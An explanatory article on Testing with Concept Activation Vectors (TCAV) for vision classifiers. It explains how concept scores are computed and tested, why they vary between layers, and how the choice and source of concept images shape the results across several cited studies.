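# Choosing concepts for layer-by-layer analysis of vision networks, and how the choice affects agreement between layers

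## How a concept is measured at one layer of a network

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "taxi" or "melanoma". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose millions of settings come from training on labelled pictures. No single setting has a meaning a person can read, so a network can do well in tests for the wrong reasons. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified melanoma classifier that gave higher melanoma scores when the skin had surgical markings. The markings cut its specificity, the share of harmless lesions it classed as harmless, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

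Concept-based interpretability aims to catch such problems by describing networks in terms people already use. A concept is a property a person can name, such as a colour, a texture, an object part or a clinical sign. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the field's most influential methods, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst represents a concept with example images, finds a matching direction inside the trained network, and measures how the output responds to changes along that direction. Analysts usually test many concepts together, and the full set, with the images for each, is called a concept library. They also have to choose which layer of the network to examine, and the result can differ between layers.

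### Layers, activations and logits

A convolutional network, the most common type in this research, processes a picture in layers. The picture enters as a grid of pixel values. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across the grid and outputs one new grid, or channel, per filter, with high values wherever the filter's pattern fits. The next layer does the same to those grids, so later layers can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Near the end, an average-pooling layer typically replaces each grid with its mean. A final linear layer then takes weighted sums of these means to produce a logit for each class, which is the network's raw score for that class before conversion to a probability.

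A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one image. Listed in order, they form a vector, which represents the image as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. In ResNet-50, a standard fifty-layer classifier, the last convolutional stage outputs 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 values for an ordinary input, or 100,352 activations. Average pooling reduces these to 2,048.

To study layer $l$, it helps to split the network in two there, as the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) does. The bottom part, $f_l$, turns an image $x$ into the layer's activations, $f_l(x)$. The top part turns those activations into logits, and $h_{l,k}$ is the part of it that computes the logit of class $k$. TCAV uses the bottom part to find the concept and the top part to test whether the concept affects the class logit.

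### Finding the concept vector

The analyst begins with a probe dataset of positive images, which show the concept, and negative images for comparison. For "striped", the positives might be photographs of striped fabric, walls and animals, and the negatives randomly chosen photographs. These datasets are small by machine learning standards. Kim and colleagues got usable results for some concepts from 30 search engine pictures. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) used 50 positives per concept and ten sets of 50 random photographs. Captum's *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for an open-source software library, uses 120 pictures each for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", and warns users to keep the random pictures distinct from both the concept pictures and the zebra pictures they will test.

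The analyst runs every image through the network up to layer $l$ and records the activations there, then fits a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the positives from the negatives. For a vector of activations $a$, the classifier computes $w \cdot a + b$ and labels the image "striped" if the result is above zero. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side. It is called the concept activation vector, or CAV, and is usually written $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$. Moving the activations along $w$ raises the classifier's output fastest, so $w$ is taken as the direction of "more striped".

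A successful fit shows that the layer's activations carry information about stripes, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Lee and colleagues relay the same warning about classifiers fitted to activations in general, which may pick up a mere correlation. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) separate the two questions in *α-TCAV*. The linear classifier's accuracy is evidence about whether the network encodes the concept, and a second step has to establish whether the prediction depends on it.

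### From the vector to a score

For the second step the analyst switches to images of the class under study, say zebras, and works out what would happen to the zebra logit if each image's activations moved a very small distance along the concept vector. Kim and colleagues define this sensitivity as a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

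The fraction in the middle is the change in the logit divided by the size of the step. In practice, software computes the sensitivity from the right-hand side. One backward pass through the top part of the network gives the gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$, which contains the rate at which the logit changes with each activation. The software then multiplies the gradient entry by entry with the concept vector and adds up the products. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit for that image.

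The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive, where $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes almost none towards it, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

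An invented example with only two activations makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the striped images cluster around the point (4, 5) and the random images around (1, 1), and both clouds are round and equally wide. The best boundary then crosses the line between the two centres at right angles, so the concept vector points along (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, it is (0.6, 0.8). Four zebra images have these gradients:

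| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| Second | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | yes |
| Third | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | yes |
| Fourth | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | no |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score is the fraction of images with a positive sensitivity, regardless of its size, so the second image, with a sensitivity of 0.2, counts as much as the first, with a sensitivity of 2. The score therefore does not mean that stripes account for three quarters of the prediction.

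The example also shows that the score can be sensitive to small changes in the concept vector, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If a different draw of random images had turned the vector by about 21 degrees, to (0.28, 0.96), the sensitivity of the second image would have been 0.28 − 0.48 = −0.2. The other three would have kept their signs, and the score would have dropped to 0.5, which indicates no effect.

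At the penultimate layer, often the average-pooling layer, only the final linear classifier remains. The logit is then a weighted sum, $w_k \cdot a + b_k$, whose gradient is $w_k$ for every image, so all images have the same sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v_C$. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single vector can therefore score only exactly 0 or exactly 1. This score depends only on the sign of $w_k \cdot v_C$ and doesn't measure how zebra images differ from one another.

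### Repeating the fit, and the null score

Because the negative images are drawn at random, the concept vector is partly random too. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept in the same network may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random images. The variance of the score often does not shrink with it, because sensitivities close to zero keep changing sign between runs even when the vector is precise. Averaging over several runs steadies the score, so analysts fit the vector many times, using the same positives and a fresh set of negatives each time.

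Repetition also guards against a worse problem, which is that a meaningless vector can get a high TCAV score. A linear classifier will return a vector for any two sets of images, even two sets of random photographs, and that vector will have a score. If the gradients of the zebra images all point roughly the same way, almost any vector will have a dot product of the same sign with nearly all of them, so its score will be close to 0 or 1. One high score is therefore not evidence that the concept matters to the network.

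Fitting vectors many times reveals which are meaningless, because meaningless vectors are about as likely to point towards the class as away from it, and their scores average near the middle of the range. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) fit vectors to pairs of random image sets and take the mean of the resulting TCAV scores. They use this mean, the null score, as the baseline for judging every real concept at that layer, and find that it is often very close to 0.5. Kim and colleagues assume a null score of 0.5.

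A t-test then compares the concept's scores with the baseline by dividing the gap between the means by its uncertainty, which is larger when the scores are more scattered. Suppose thirty "striped" vectors have a mean score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the baseline is 0.5. The uncertainty of the mean is 0.15 divided by the square root of 30, or about 0.027. The gap of 0.10 is 3.7 times the uncertainty, and one that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. With a standard deviation of 0.40, the same gap is only 1.4 times the uncertainty. It would occur by chance nearly one time in five, so the analyst would discard the concept at that layer.

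Papers differ in how many fits they make and what threshold they use. Kim and colleagues typically make 500 fits and tighten the threshold to allow for multiple tests. Nicolson and colleagues make 30 and require a probability below 0.01, while Aslam and colleagues also make 30 but accept 0.05. The number of fits matters because, with 500, even the widely scattered scores in the example would easily pass. Passing shows only that the average differs from chance, not that the concept matters a lot. The test is still useful. In GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, Kim and colleagues found a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class at one middle layer, and the test rejected it.

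### Does the score track what a network uses?

To check TCAV, experimenters need to know already which features a network uses. Kim and colleagues trained four networks for this purpose on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. The share of wrong captions differed for each network, so that a network could learn to classify by the object, the caption or both. To find out which, they removed the captions and measured accuracy again. Accuracy would stay high if the network had relied on the object.

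The TCAV scores closely tracked the networks' accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, both this accuracy and the score of the object concept stayed high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the training captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. With these maps, people answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

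TCAV did less well in later tests. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with the same three kinds of object, but replaced the captions with small coloured squares, each bearing a letter. TCAV's scores were correct for the network trained without the squares. For the networks trained with them, it gave high scores to both squares and objects, even where accuracy had fallen on pictures with the wrong square. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the way TCAV counts how often a concept raises the logit but ignores by how much, so it can't show which of two concepts has the stronger effect.

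The most demanding check of TCAV so far is by Rahman and colleagues, who trained 16 networks to detect one known skin feature each, using training images matched on six other features. TCAV identified the right feature in 11 of the 12 convolutional networks but in none of the four vision transformers. Its ranking of the whole list of concepts was unstable, with a mean rank correlation of only 0.32 between networks of the same design trained from different random starts. TCAV therefore seems fairly good at finding the dominant concept in a convolutional network, but much worse at ranking the rest.

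### A separate answer at every layer

The concept vector, the gradients and the null score are all specific to one layer. To measure the concept at another layer, an analyst has to collect new activations, fit a new boundary and derive a new vector, usually with a different number of dimensions. The procedure does not link the results from the two layers.

A linear classifier can detect a concept accurately at a layer where the concept appears to have no influence on the network's output. Nicolson and colleagues tested "striped" at several layers of a ResNet-50, and the classifier recognised striped images with more than 96% accuracy at every one. According to the scores, stripes made the classes "tiger" and "leopard" more likely at a layer close to the output, but appeared to have no influence on either class at earlier layers. In a smaller network trained on synthetic shapes, the concept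 "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

He and colleagues point out that this leaves the analyst without a principled way to choose a layer. An analyst who tested only the earlier layers of that ResNet-50 would have reported that stripes are irrelevant to its tiger predictions, but would have reported the opposite after testing only the later layer, with a significance test supporting either result.

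## What a concept library contains and where its concepts come from

A TCAV score covers one concept, one class and one layer. To describe a network more broadly, an analyst tests a library of concepts. Building the library involves choosing which concepts to include, which images represent each concept, and which classes to test each concept against.

Two libraries can use the same concept name but measure different things. He et al. fitted their "striped" vector by comparing striped pictures with random photographs. For many of their tests, Kim et al. instead compared striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones, so their vector points towards "striped rather than dotted or meshed".

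The choice of classes matters just as much. Nicolson and colleagues tested 16 concepts against each of six classes, which gives 96 pairs. Some pairs, such as "waterfall" and "academic gown", have no obvious connection. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs each of 41 concepts with one class to which it might matter. It pairs "dotted" with dalmatians and "grandfather" with the tench, a fish, presumably because anglers like to pose with their catch. Researchers average over pairs like these when they report how well two layers agree, so the result depends on all three choices.

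### Collections that people have already labelled

Everyday concepts usually come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. David Bau and colleagues assembled it in 2017 for network dissection, a method that looks for single channels that respond to a concept. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the software marks the parts of each picture where a channel is most active and compares them with the region that people have outlined for a concept, such as a bird's head. It totals the area where the two overlap across the whole dataset and divides this by the total area they cover together. If the result passes a threshold, the channel counts as representing that concept.

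This comparison needs labels for individual pixels, which is what "densely labelled" means. Broden gets most of its labels by pooling five older collections. ADE20K and Pascal-Context supply objects and scenes, Pascal-Part supplies parts of objects, OpenSurfaces supplies materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplies textures, where each label covers a whole picture. Broden also has colour labels. TCAV needs only a set of pictures for each concept, so an analyst can take Broden's pictures for "striped" or "car" and ignore the pixel labels.

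Broden takes little work to use because its images are already labelled, but it has only the concepts its labellers chose. To test "anemone", Nicolson and colleagues had to pick pictures by hand from the photographs of anemone fish in ImageNet, the thousand-class collection that most of the networks in this research were trained on.

Other datasets have yes-or-no labels for each picture. CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces, records 40 attributes, including "young", "eyeglasses" and "bald". Aslam and colleagues used four of them as concepts (bald, mustache, lipstick and necktie), with 200 images each. The labels also provide negative examples from the same kind of picture, such as faces without a necktie.

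The drawback is that attributes of real people tend to occur together. In CelebA, about 99.35% of people with blond hair wear no necktie. Aslam and colleagues used this correlation to check their concept vectors, reasoning that a network trained to recognise blond hair might learn to treat a necktie as evidence against it. "Necktie" did score close to 1 for the non-blond class at most of the layers they tested. An analyst who did not know about the correlation might have been puzzled by that score.

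Medical concepts need expert labels, which are expensive and scarce. Derm7pt is a public collection of skin lesion images with labels for the signs on a seven-point checklist for melanoma, such as streaks, dots and the pattern of pigment. The labels record whether a sign is regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues used 12 of its clinical concepts and Aslam and colleagues used eight, both with 70 images per concept. Nicolson and colleagues used Derm7pt because the images from the earlier skin cancer study they were following up are not public.

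Even with expert labels, the analyst has to decide which labels to treat as separate concepts. Derm7pt distinguishes diffuse from localised regular pigmentation, but Aslam and colleagues merged the two into "typical pigmentation". Expert labels also cover only what doctors look for, while a network may rely on other features. Nicolson and colleagues therefore labelled three more concepts themselves: rulers, dark borders and dark corners. None of these is a sign of disease, but a network could use any of them as a shortcut.

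Labels are easiest to get when a computer draws the images. The Simple Concept Database (SCDB) consists of large geometric shapes with smaller shapes inside them, in random colours and orientations. Ten small shapes, including the cross, star and tripod, serve as concepts, and combinations of them define two classes. Each image has masks marking where the concepts are, which Aslam and colleagues used to make 200 concept images per shape. Nicolson and colleagues built a comparable dataset, Elements, in which they control how concepts and classes are related. Drawn shapes can test whether a method recovers a known answer, but they can't show how a network handles fur, grass or faces.

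### Pictures from a search engine, and groups found by software

If no labelled collection contains a concept, the analyst can search for pictures of it. Kim and colleagues did this for the class "dumbbell", using 30 pictures per concept, and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. This is consistent with an earlier experiment in which researchers used a network to generate an image of a dumbbell, and the image included an arm.

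With a search engine, researchers can test almost any concept that has a name, but someone has to check the results and remove unsuitable pictures. Astolfi and colleagues collected 100 pictures by hand for each of eight concepts, including "fin", "cast iron" and "leopard print". They describe this kind of work as labour-intensive and often impractical, which limits how many concepts a study can cover.

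Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds groups of pictures before anyone names them. According to Lee and colleagues, the software takes images of one class, cuts each into segments at several resolutions, and groups similar segments. Each group then serves as the positive images for a concept in TCAV.

ACE needs no concept labels, and the analyst doesn't have to guess in advance which concepts might matter. But the groups have no names, so a person has to look at each one and decide whether it shows wheels, grey metal or nothing in particular. The segments also come only from images of the class, so ACE can't find a concept that those images lack. For zebras, it would be unlikely to find "dotted", although testing that concept helps to show whether a high score for "striped" means anything.

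Newer systems find and name concepts automatically, so it is important to check that people see the same thing in them. *CFM* (2026) describes a vision model that does both and tests its concepts with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. For each concept, workers saw the five images that activated it most strongly, with maps of where it appeared, and judged whether the images had something consistent in common. In separate tasks, they rated concept names and the relationships between 990 pairs of concepts. The study sampled equally from rare and common concepts, because how often a concept occurs might affect how easily people recognise it. Showing people the images directly tests whether a concept means something to them. However, the five strongest images are the most likely to look alike, and a concept can be much less clear in images that activate it weakly.

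### Vocabularies from language models

A language model can supply a long list of concept names within minutes. Lee and colleagues describe early methods that took their concepts from the knowledge base ConceptNet, the 20,000 most common English words, or the language model GPT-3.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) controls the output more tightly than earlier work. It uses OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write exactly 25 concepts for each ImageNet class under study. Each concept must be two or three words long and describe something visible, such as a part, texture, shape, setting or action. The prompt rules out the class name and its synonyms, since "zebra" would not help explain the class "zebra". It also rules out concepts the model has already suggested, to keep the list varied. Two filters then check the results, one based on wording and the other on CLIP, a model that represents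 images and text as vectors in a shared space, with images close to captions that describe them.

A concept library needs a vector for each concept name, obtained from images or in some other way. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, get their vectors without concept images. For each concept, they write several captions that mention it, turn each caption into a vector with CLIP, and average the results. They also learn a linear map between CLIP's vectors and those of the network under study, which lets them remove a concept from the network's internal representation of an image and see whether the prediction changes.

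The approach makes large vocabularies practical. Canizales and colleagues used 150 to 300 concepts per network, far more than anyone would want to illustrate by hand. But every result depends on the accuracy of the map. They learned maps for one point in each network, so a comparison between layers would need a new map for every layer. If two layers then disagreed, the cause might be a poor map at one of them.

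Researchers increasingly use other models to check the quality of these vocabularies. Canizales and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge whether concepts were relevant. In *PriCBMs* (2026), which describes a system for recognising private content in pictures, three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5) rated each concept from 1 to 5, with higher scores for concepts that were correct, visible in the image and specific. The system's concepts scored higher on average than those from LaBo, an earlier method, and those from versions of the system that lacked some or all of its concept-selection steps.

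Using three raters makes the result depend less on one model's quirks, but all three may still miss the same problems. The ratings also measure only whether a concept sensibly describes the picture. A phrase can describe a zebra accurately and correspond to nothing inside the network, so a good rating can't replace a test of the concept vector.

### Pictures from image generators

Analysts can also turn a name into a concept by using an image generator to produce as many pictures of it as they want. Astolfi and colleagues tested how well generated pictures can replace real ones. They had between 50 and 120 real images for each of their 41 concepts, 3,860 in all, and generated 200 images per concept with each of Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GPT-Image-1. They used one fixed prompt to request realistic close-ups of textures and another to request photographs of objects in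 a natural setting.

With Flux and Stable Diffusion, generating the pictures for each concept took 5 to 10 minutes on a consumer graphics card. GPT-Image-1 cost about $150 in total, including edits to the class photographs for a later test.

The concept vectors from generated pictures only partly matched those from real ones. Astolfi and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Similarity varied a lot between concepts. "Guitarist" scored between 0.70 and 0.82 depending on the generator, but "cast iron" scored only between 0.16 and 0.31. An analyst who checked a few easy concepts could therefore greatly overestimate the match for the rest.

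Part of the problem seems to be that generated pictures vary too little. When Astolfi and colleagues split a concept's pictures into two sets and fitted a vector to each, the two vectors were always more alike for generated pictures than for real ones. In a comparison using CLIP, real pictures of a concept had an average similarity of 0.74 to one another and between 0.67 and 0.71 to generated pictures, while generated pictures had a similarity of between 0.86 and 0.91 to one another. This suggests that the generators mostly produce pictures of the right concept, but with too little variety. A vector that barely changes between samples may therefore look reliable because its pictures cover too little of the concept.

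Astolfi and colleagues then measured the effect on explanations using Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that measures how strongly a concept contributes to a class. Replacing real concept pictures with generated ones changed the scores by about 0.04 on average. That is more than the average drop of 0.031 in the scores from real concept pictures when the researchers used GPT-Image-1 to edit the concept out of the class photographs. The scores from generated pictures fell by about half as much after the same edits, between 0.013 and 0.016, so they were less sensitive to whether the concept was present.

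These results come from the last two convolutional layers of four networks, so they do not show whether generated pictures would make early and late layers agree more or less than real pictures do. Until someone tests that, a layer comparison based on generated pictures needs some real ones as a check.

### Four libraries used to compare layers

Much of the evidence on how TCAV scores vary between layers comes from four libraries, which differ in almost every respect.

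| Library | Concepts | Classes | Source of images | Images per concept | Negative images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Colours, textures, objects, gender and race; signs of eye disease in a medical test | A few chosen concepts for each class | Broden, a face dataset, ImageNet and image search; retinal images | 30 for concepts from image search; not stated for others | Random images, or images of competing concepts |
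| Nicolson and colleagues (ImageNet) | 16: three textures, 13 objects and pieces of scenery | Six, each tested with every concept (96 pairs) | Mostly Broden, some picked by hand | Not stated | 30 sets of random images |
| He and colleagues | Nine textures | Three, with three textures each (nine pairs) | Broden | 50 | Ten sets of 50 random ImageNet images |
| Aslam and colleagues | 28 stated, 26 listed: face attributes, skin signs, shapes, "stripes" and three text concepts | 50 pairs stated | CelebA, Derm7pt, SCDB, Broden and text | 200 for CelebA and SCDB, 70 for Derm7pt; not stated for "stripes" | CelebA and Derm7pt: images without the attribute or sign; SCDB: images of the other shapes; not stated for "stripes" |

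The library of Aslam and colleagues looks like the broadest. They report 28 unique concepts, but their appendix describes only 26: four from CelebA, eight from Derm7pt, ten from SCDB, two from a dataset of online comments ("obscene" and "insult"), one made of text that ChatGPT wrote ("neutral"), and "stripes" for ImageNet. Counting "necktie" twice, because it appears in two tasks, and including the random set among the Derm7pt concepts would give 28. Only 23 of the 26 listed concepts are visual.

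The image datasets alone would account for all 50 concept-class pairs if each concept was tested against both classes wherever there were two. CelebA would then give 10 pairs, the skin lesions 16 and SCDB 20, and "stripes" would add four, paired with zebras, lions, leopards and tigers. On this count, 46 of the 50 pairs come from networks that choose between two classes. In such a network, whatever raises one class's score tends to lower the other's, so testing a concept against both classes adds little new information, and the 46 pairs are closer to 23 independent tests.

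### What each library leaves out

A library cannot reveal the influence of a concept it does not contain. If every concept scores close to 0.5, the network may be using a concept the library lacks. Adding concepts helps only up to a point, because people can use only a limited number in an explanation.

The library of He and colleagues consists entirely of textures. Each class has one texture that clearly fits it ("striped" for zebras, "cobwebbed" for spider webs and "honeycombed" for honeycombs) and two that fit less well, such as "dotted" and "zigzagged" for zebras. This is a good way to test whether the right texture ranks first at every layer. But if a network recognised zebras partly by the grassland behind them, none of the nine pairs of class and texture would show it. The library also can't show whether layers disagree more about objects than about textures. The scores that He and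 colleagues report for their method of making layers agree are therefore evidence about textures only.

Nicolson and colleagues use a broader library for ImageNet. Besides "striped", "polka" and "meshed", it includes objects such as cars, boats and people, and scenery such as sky, snow and trees. It has no colours or parts of objects, so it suits some classes poorly. For example, they test acoustic guitars against "sea" and "snow", but not against strings, a sound hole or a wooden body, which are probably the best clues to an acoustic guitar.

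Testing every concept against every class prevents anyone from selecting only the pairs likely to give a clear result, so the library is better suited than a set of hand-picked pairs to estimating how often layers disagree. However, the estimate includes many pairs in which the concept probably has little to do with the class, and layers might agree more or less often on those than on the pairs an analyst would care about.

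Kim and colleagues picked a few concepts for each class, often to test a suspicion. For example, they tested four racial groups as concepts for the ping-pong ball class and three kinds of tie for the suit class. This works well for investigating a particular bias, but it can't give a general rate of disagreement between layers, because the concepts are not a representative sample of any larger set. They also used competing concepts as negatives, so a high score for "striped" against other textures shows that stripes favour the zebra class more than those textures do, but not how much texture matters to the class.

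The library of Aslam and colleagues has only one concept, "stripes", for ImageNet, which contains ordinary photographs in a thousand classes. The library's faces, skin lesions and drawn shapes all belong to tasks with two classes. If layers behave differently on ImageNet than on the other datasets, the cause could be the larger number of classes, the photographs or something peculiar to stripes. Separating these explanations would take at least a second ImageNet concept, preferably one that is not a texture.

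## Concept images unlike the training images, and concepts that are hard to learn

Even a library with the right concepts can give misleading results if its images look unlike the network's training images. Analysts seldom choose concept images freely and mostly rely on parts of Broden. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of images matters by explaining one network with two different collections. They also asked whether networks can learn the concepts in such collections, and how many concepts people can use.

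### One scene classifier, two collections of images

The network was a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, trained on the Places365 dataset to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained it once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal.

The study's simplest explanations used a linear formula for each scene instead of concept vectors. The formula predicted the network's output from the concepts people had marked in the image, and a penalty during fitting kept the list of concepts short. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", the top concepts were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

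Network dissection, which names single channels, was just as sensitive. Of 123 channels, 60 got very different names from the two collections according to the main text, and 69 according to the appendix. One channel was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The appendix also counts some milder changes, such as "car" to "bus" and "sea" to "boat".

A channel might respond to both pool tables and horses, with each collection revealing only one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this is rare, because only seven of the 69 channels passed the usual overlap threshold for both names. But this check can't rule out channels with two meanings. In a collection with few horses, even a channel that responded to every horse would score low for "horse", because most of the area it marks would show something else.

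The collections differ in content. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

To measure how well each collection matches Places365, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's final layer from scratch to reproduce the network's original predictions on the collection's images. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They call these figures upper bounds on how much of the network each collection can explain, which seems too strong because the original final layer would have matched every prediction. The shortfall shows how much the retrained layer failed to learn from the available images, and Pascal has only about half as many as ADE20k. The test is still an easy way to compare collections of similar size.

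### Different vectors, or noisy ones?

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors at the penultimate layer for 32 fairly common concepts, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC (the chance that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it) of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. The highest cosine similarity was 0.267, for "ceiling". For "sofa" it was −0.009, although both classifiers had an AUC above 91%.

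The text gives the average similarity as 0.078 and the table gives 0.087. The 32 values in the appendix have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so the text probably reports the median.

Either figure is low, but it doesn't by itself show that the collections caused the difference. Concept vectors are partly noise, so two vectors fitted to different images from the same collection would also differ. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how much, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from changing collections. Two random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative, and the average over 32 such pairs would be very close to zero. The vectors for the same concept are therefore more similar than random directions would be.

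In *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) made the missing comparison in a small study of chest X-rays. Their network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They fitted vectors for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on images from two hospital datasets, NIH and CheXpert, using 250 positive and 250 negative images for each vector.

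| Vectors compared | Single vectors | Averages of several vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Both from NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Both from CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| One from each dataset | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Concept vector and random vector | about 0 | about 0 |

A similarity of 0.10 between datasets looks dreadful until one sees that vectors from the same dataset reach only 0.27 or 0.22. If the errors in separate fits are independent, a simple correction removes their effect:

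$$\text{corrected similarity} = \frac{\text{similarity between datasets}}{\sqrt{\text{similarity within NIH} \times \text{similarity within CheXpert}}}$$

For single vectors this gives 0.10 / √(0.27 × 0.22), or about 0.42. The averaged vectors, which contain much less noise, give almost the same result. So noise explains most of the low similarity between single vectors, but a real difference between the datasets remains. The figures for single vectors from the same dataset vary so widely that they may include each vector's perfect match with itself. If they do, the fits were even noisier.

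The correction can't be applied to the scene classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted each vector to about 12,000 images from ADE20k or 6,000 from Pascal, so their vectors should be less noisy than those fitted to 500 X-rays. But a concept found in 1% of the Pascal images would have had only about 60 positive examples. The choice of image collection probably did affect the vectors, though nobody has measured by how much.

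Two classifiers' vectors can also point in different directions without either being noisy. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) traces this to features unrelated to the concept, which a classifier uses to separate the images better. As an invented example, suppose "sofa" raises the first of two activations and leaves the second alone. In one collection of images, differences in lighting push both activations in the same direction. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel the lighting, so its vector points along (1, −1). In the other collection, background clutter pushes the activations in opposite directions. The best classifier adds them to cancel the clutter, so its vector points along (1, 1). Both classifiers separate their images perfectly, but their vectors are at right angles.

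In this example, a vector from the mean activation of the negative images to that of the positive images would point along (1, 0) in both collections. Pahde and colleagues tested such difference-of-means vectors in cases where they knew the true direction, for instance because they had added timestamps to skin images and recorded how the activations changed. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image-recognition network, these vectors were closer to the true direction than the classifier's vectors, although they separated the images less well. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector points in the right direction.

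### From different vectors to different explanations

A low cosine similarity does not necessarily change a TCAV score, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) compared explanations more directly in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. They also used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with concept images from ADE20k and Pascal, and ranked 730 concepts by importance for each of 50 scenes. Switching collections moved the important concepts by an average of 0.41 of the list's length with TCAV, and 0.19 with U-ACE, the method they propose. U-ACE estimates how uncertain each concept is and reduces the importance of concepts that are rare or poorly represented.

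The TCAV figure is less informative than it seems. Piratla and colleagues computed the scores at the last layer before the logits, where a single vector can score only 0 or 1, and they broke ties alphabetically. If they fitted one vector per concept, alphabetical order determined most of the ranking, and a concept whose score flipped could move by half the length of the list.

Their reference method is more informative because it doesn't use concept vectors. It predicts the network's output from human concept labels, much like the simple formula of Ramaswamy and colleagues. Its rankings also moved by 0.41, which noise in concept vectors can't explain. Some of the movement may come from fitting one formula to hundreds of overlapping concepts, but the result supports the view that the mix of images affects the explanation.

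Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept images that resemble the training images, but acknowledge that few labelled collections exist. They and Piratla and colleagues each fitted concept vectors at a single layer, so neither study shows whether a poor match between concept and training images makes layers disagree more. An analyst can check this by fitting vectors at every layer to separate halves of one collection, and then to a second collection. If the vectors from the two halves match at every layer, but those from the two collections diverge at only one layer, the images are a plausible reason for that layer's odd score. The halves need different positive images as well as different negative ones. Nicolson and colleagues compared 30 vectors per concept, but all of them shared the same positive images, so the comparison misses the noise that comes from the choice of those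 images.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues next compared how well a network can learn the concepts in an explanation with how well it can learn the class they are supposed to explain. They measured this with normalized average precision. To compute ordinary average precision for "toilet", one ranks all the images by the classifier's output, from highest to lowest. For each image that shows a toilet, one calculates the share of images up to and including it that show a toilet, and then averages these shares. If only two images show a toilet and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

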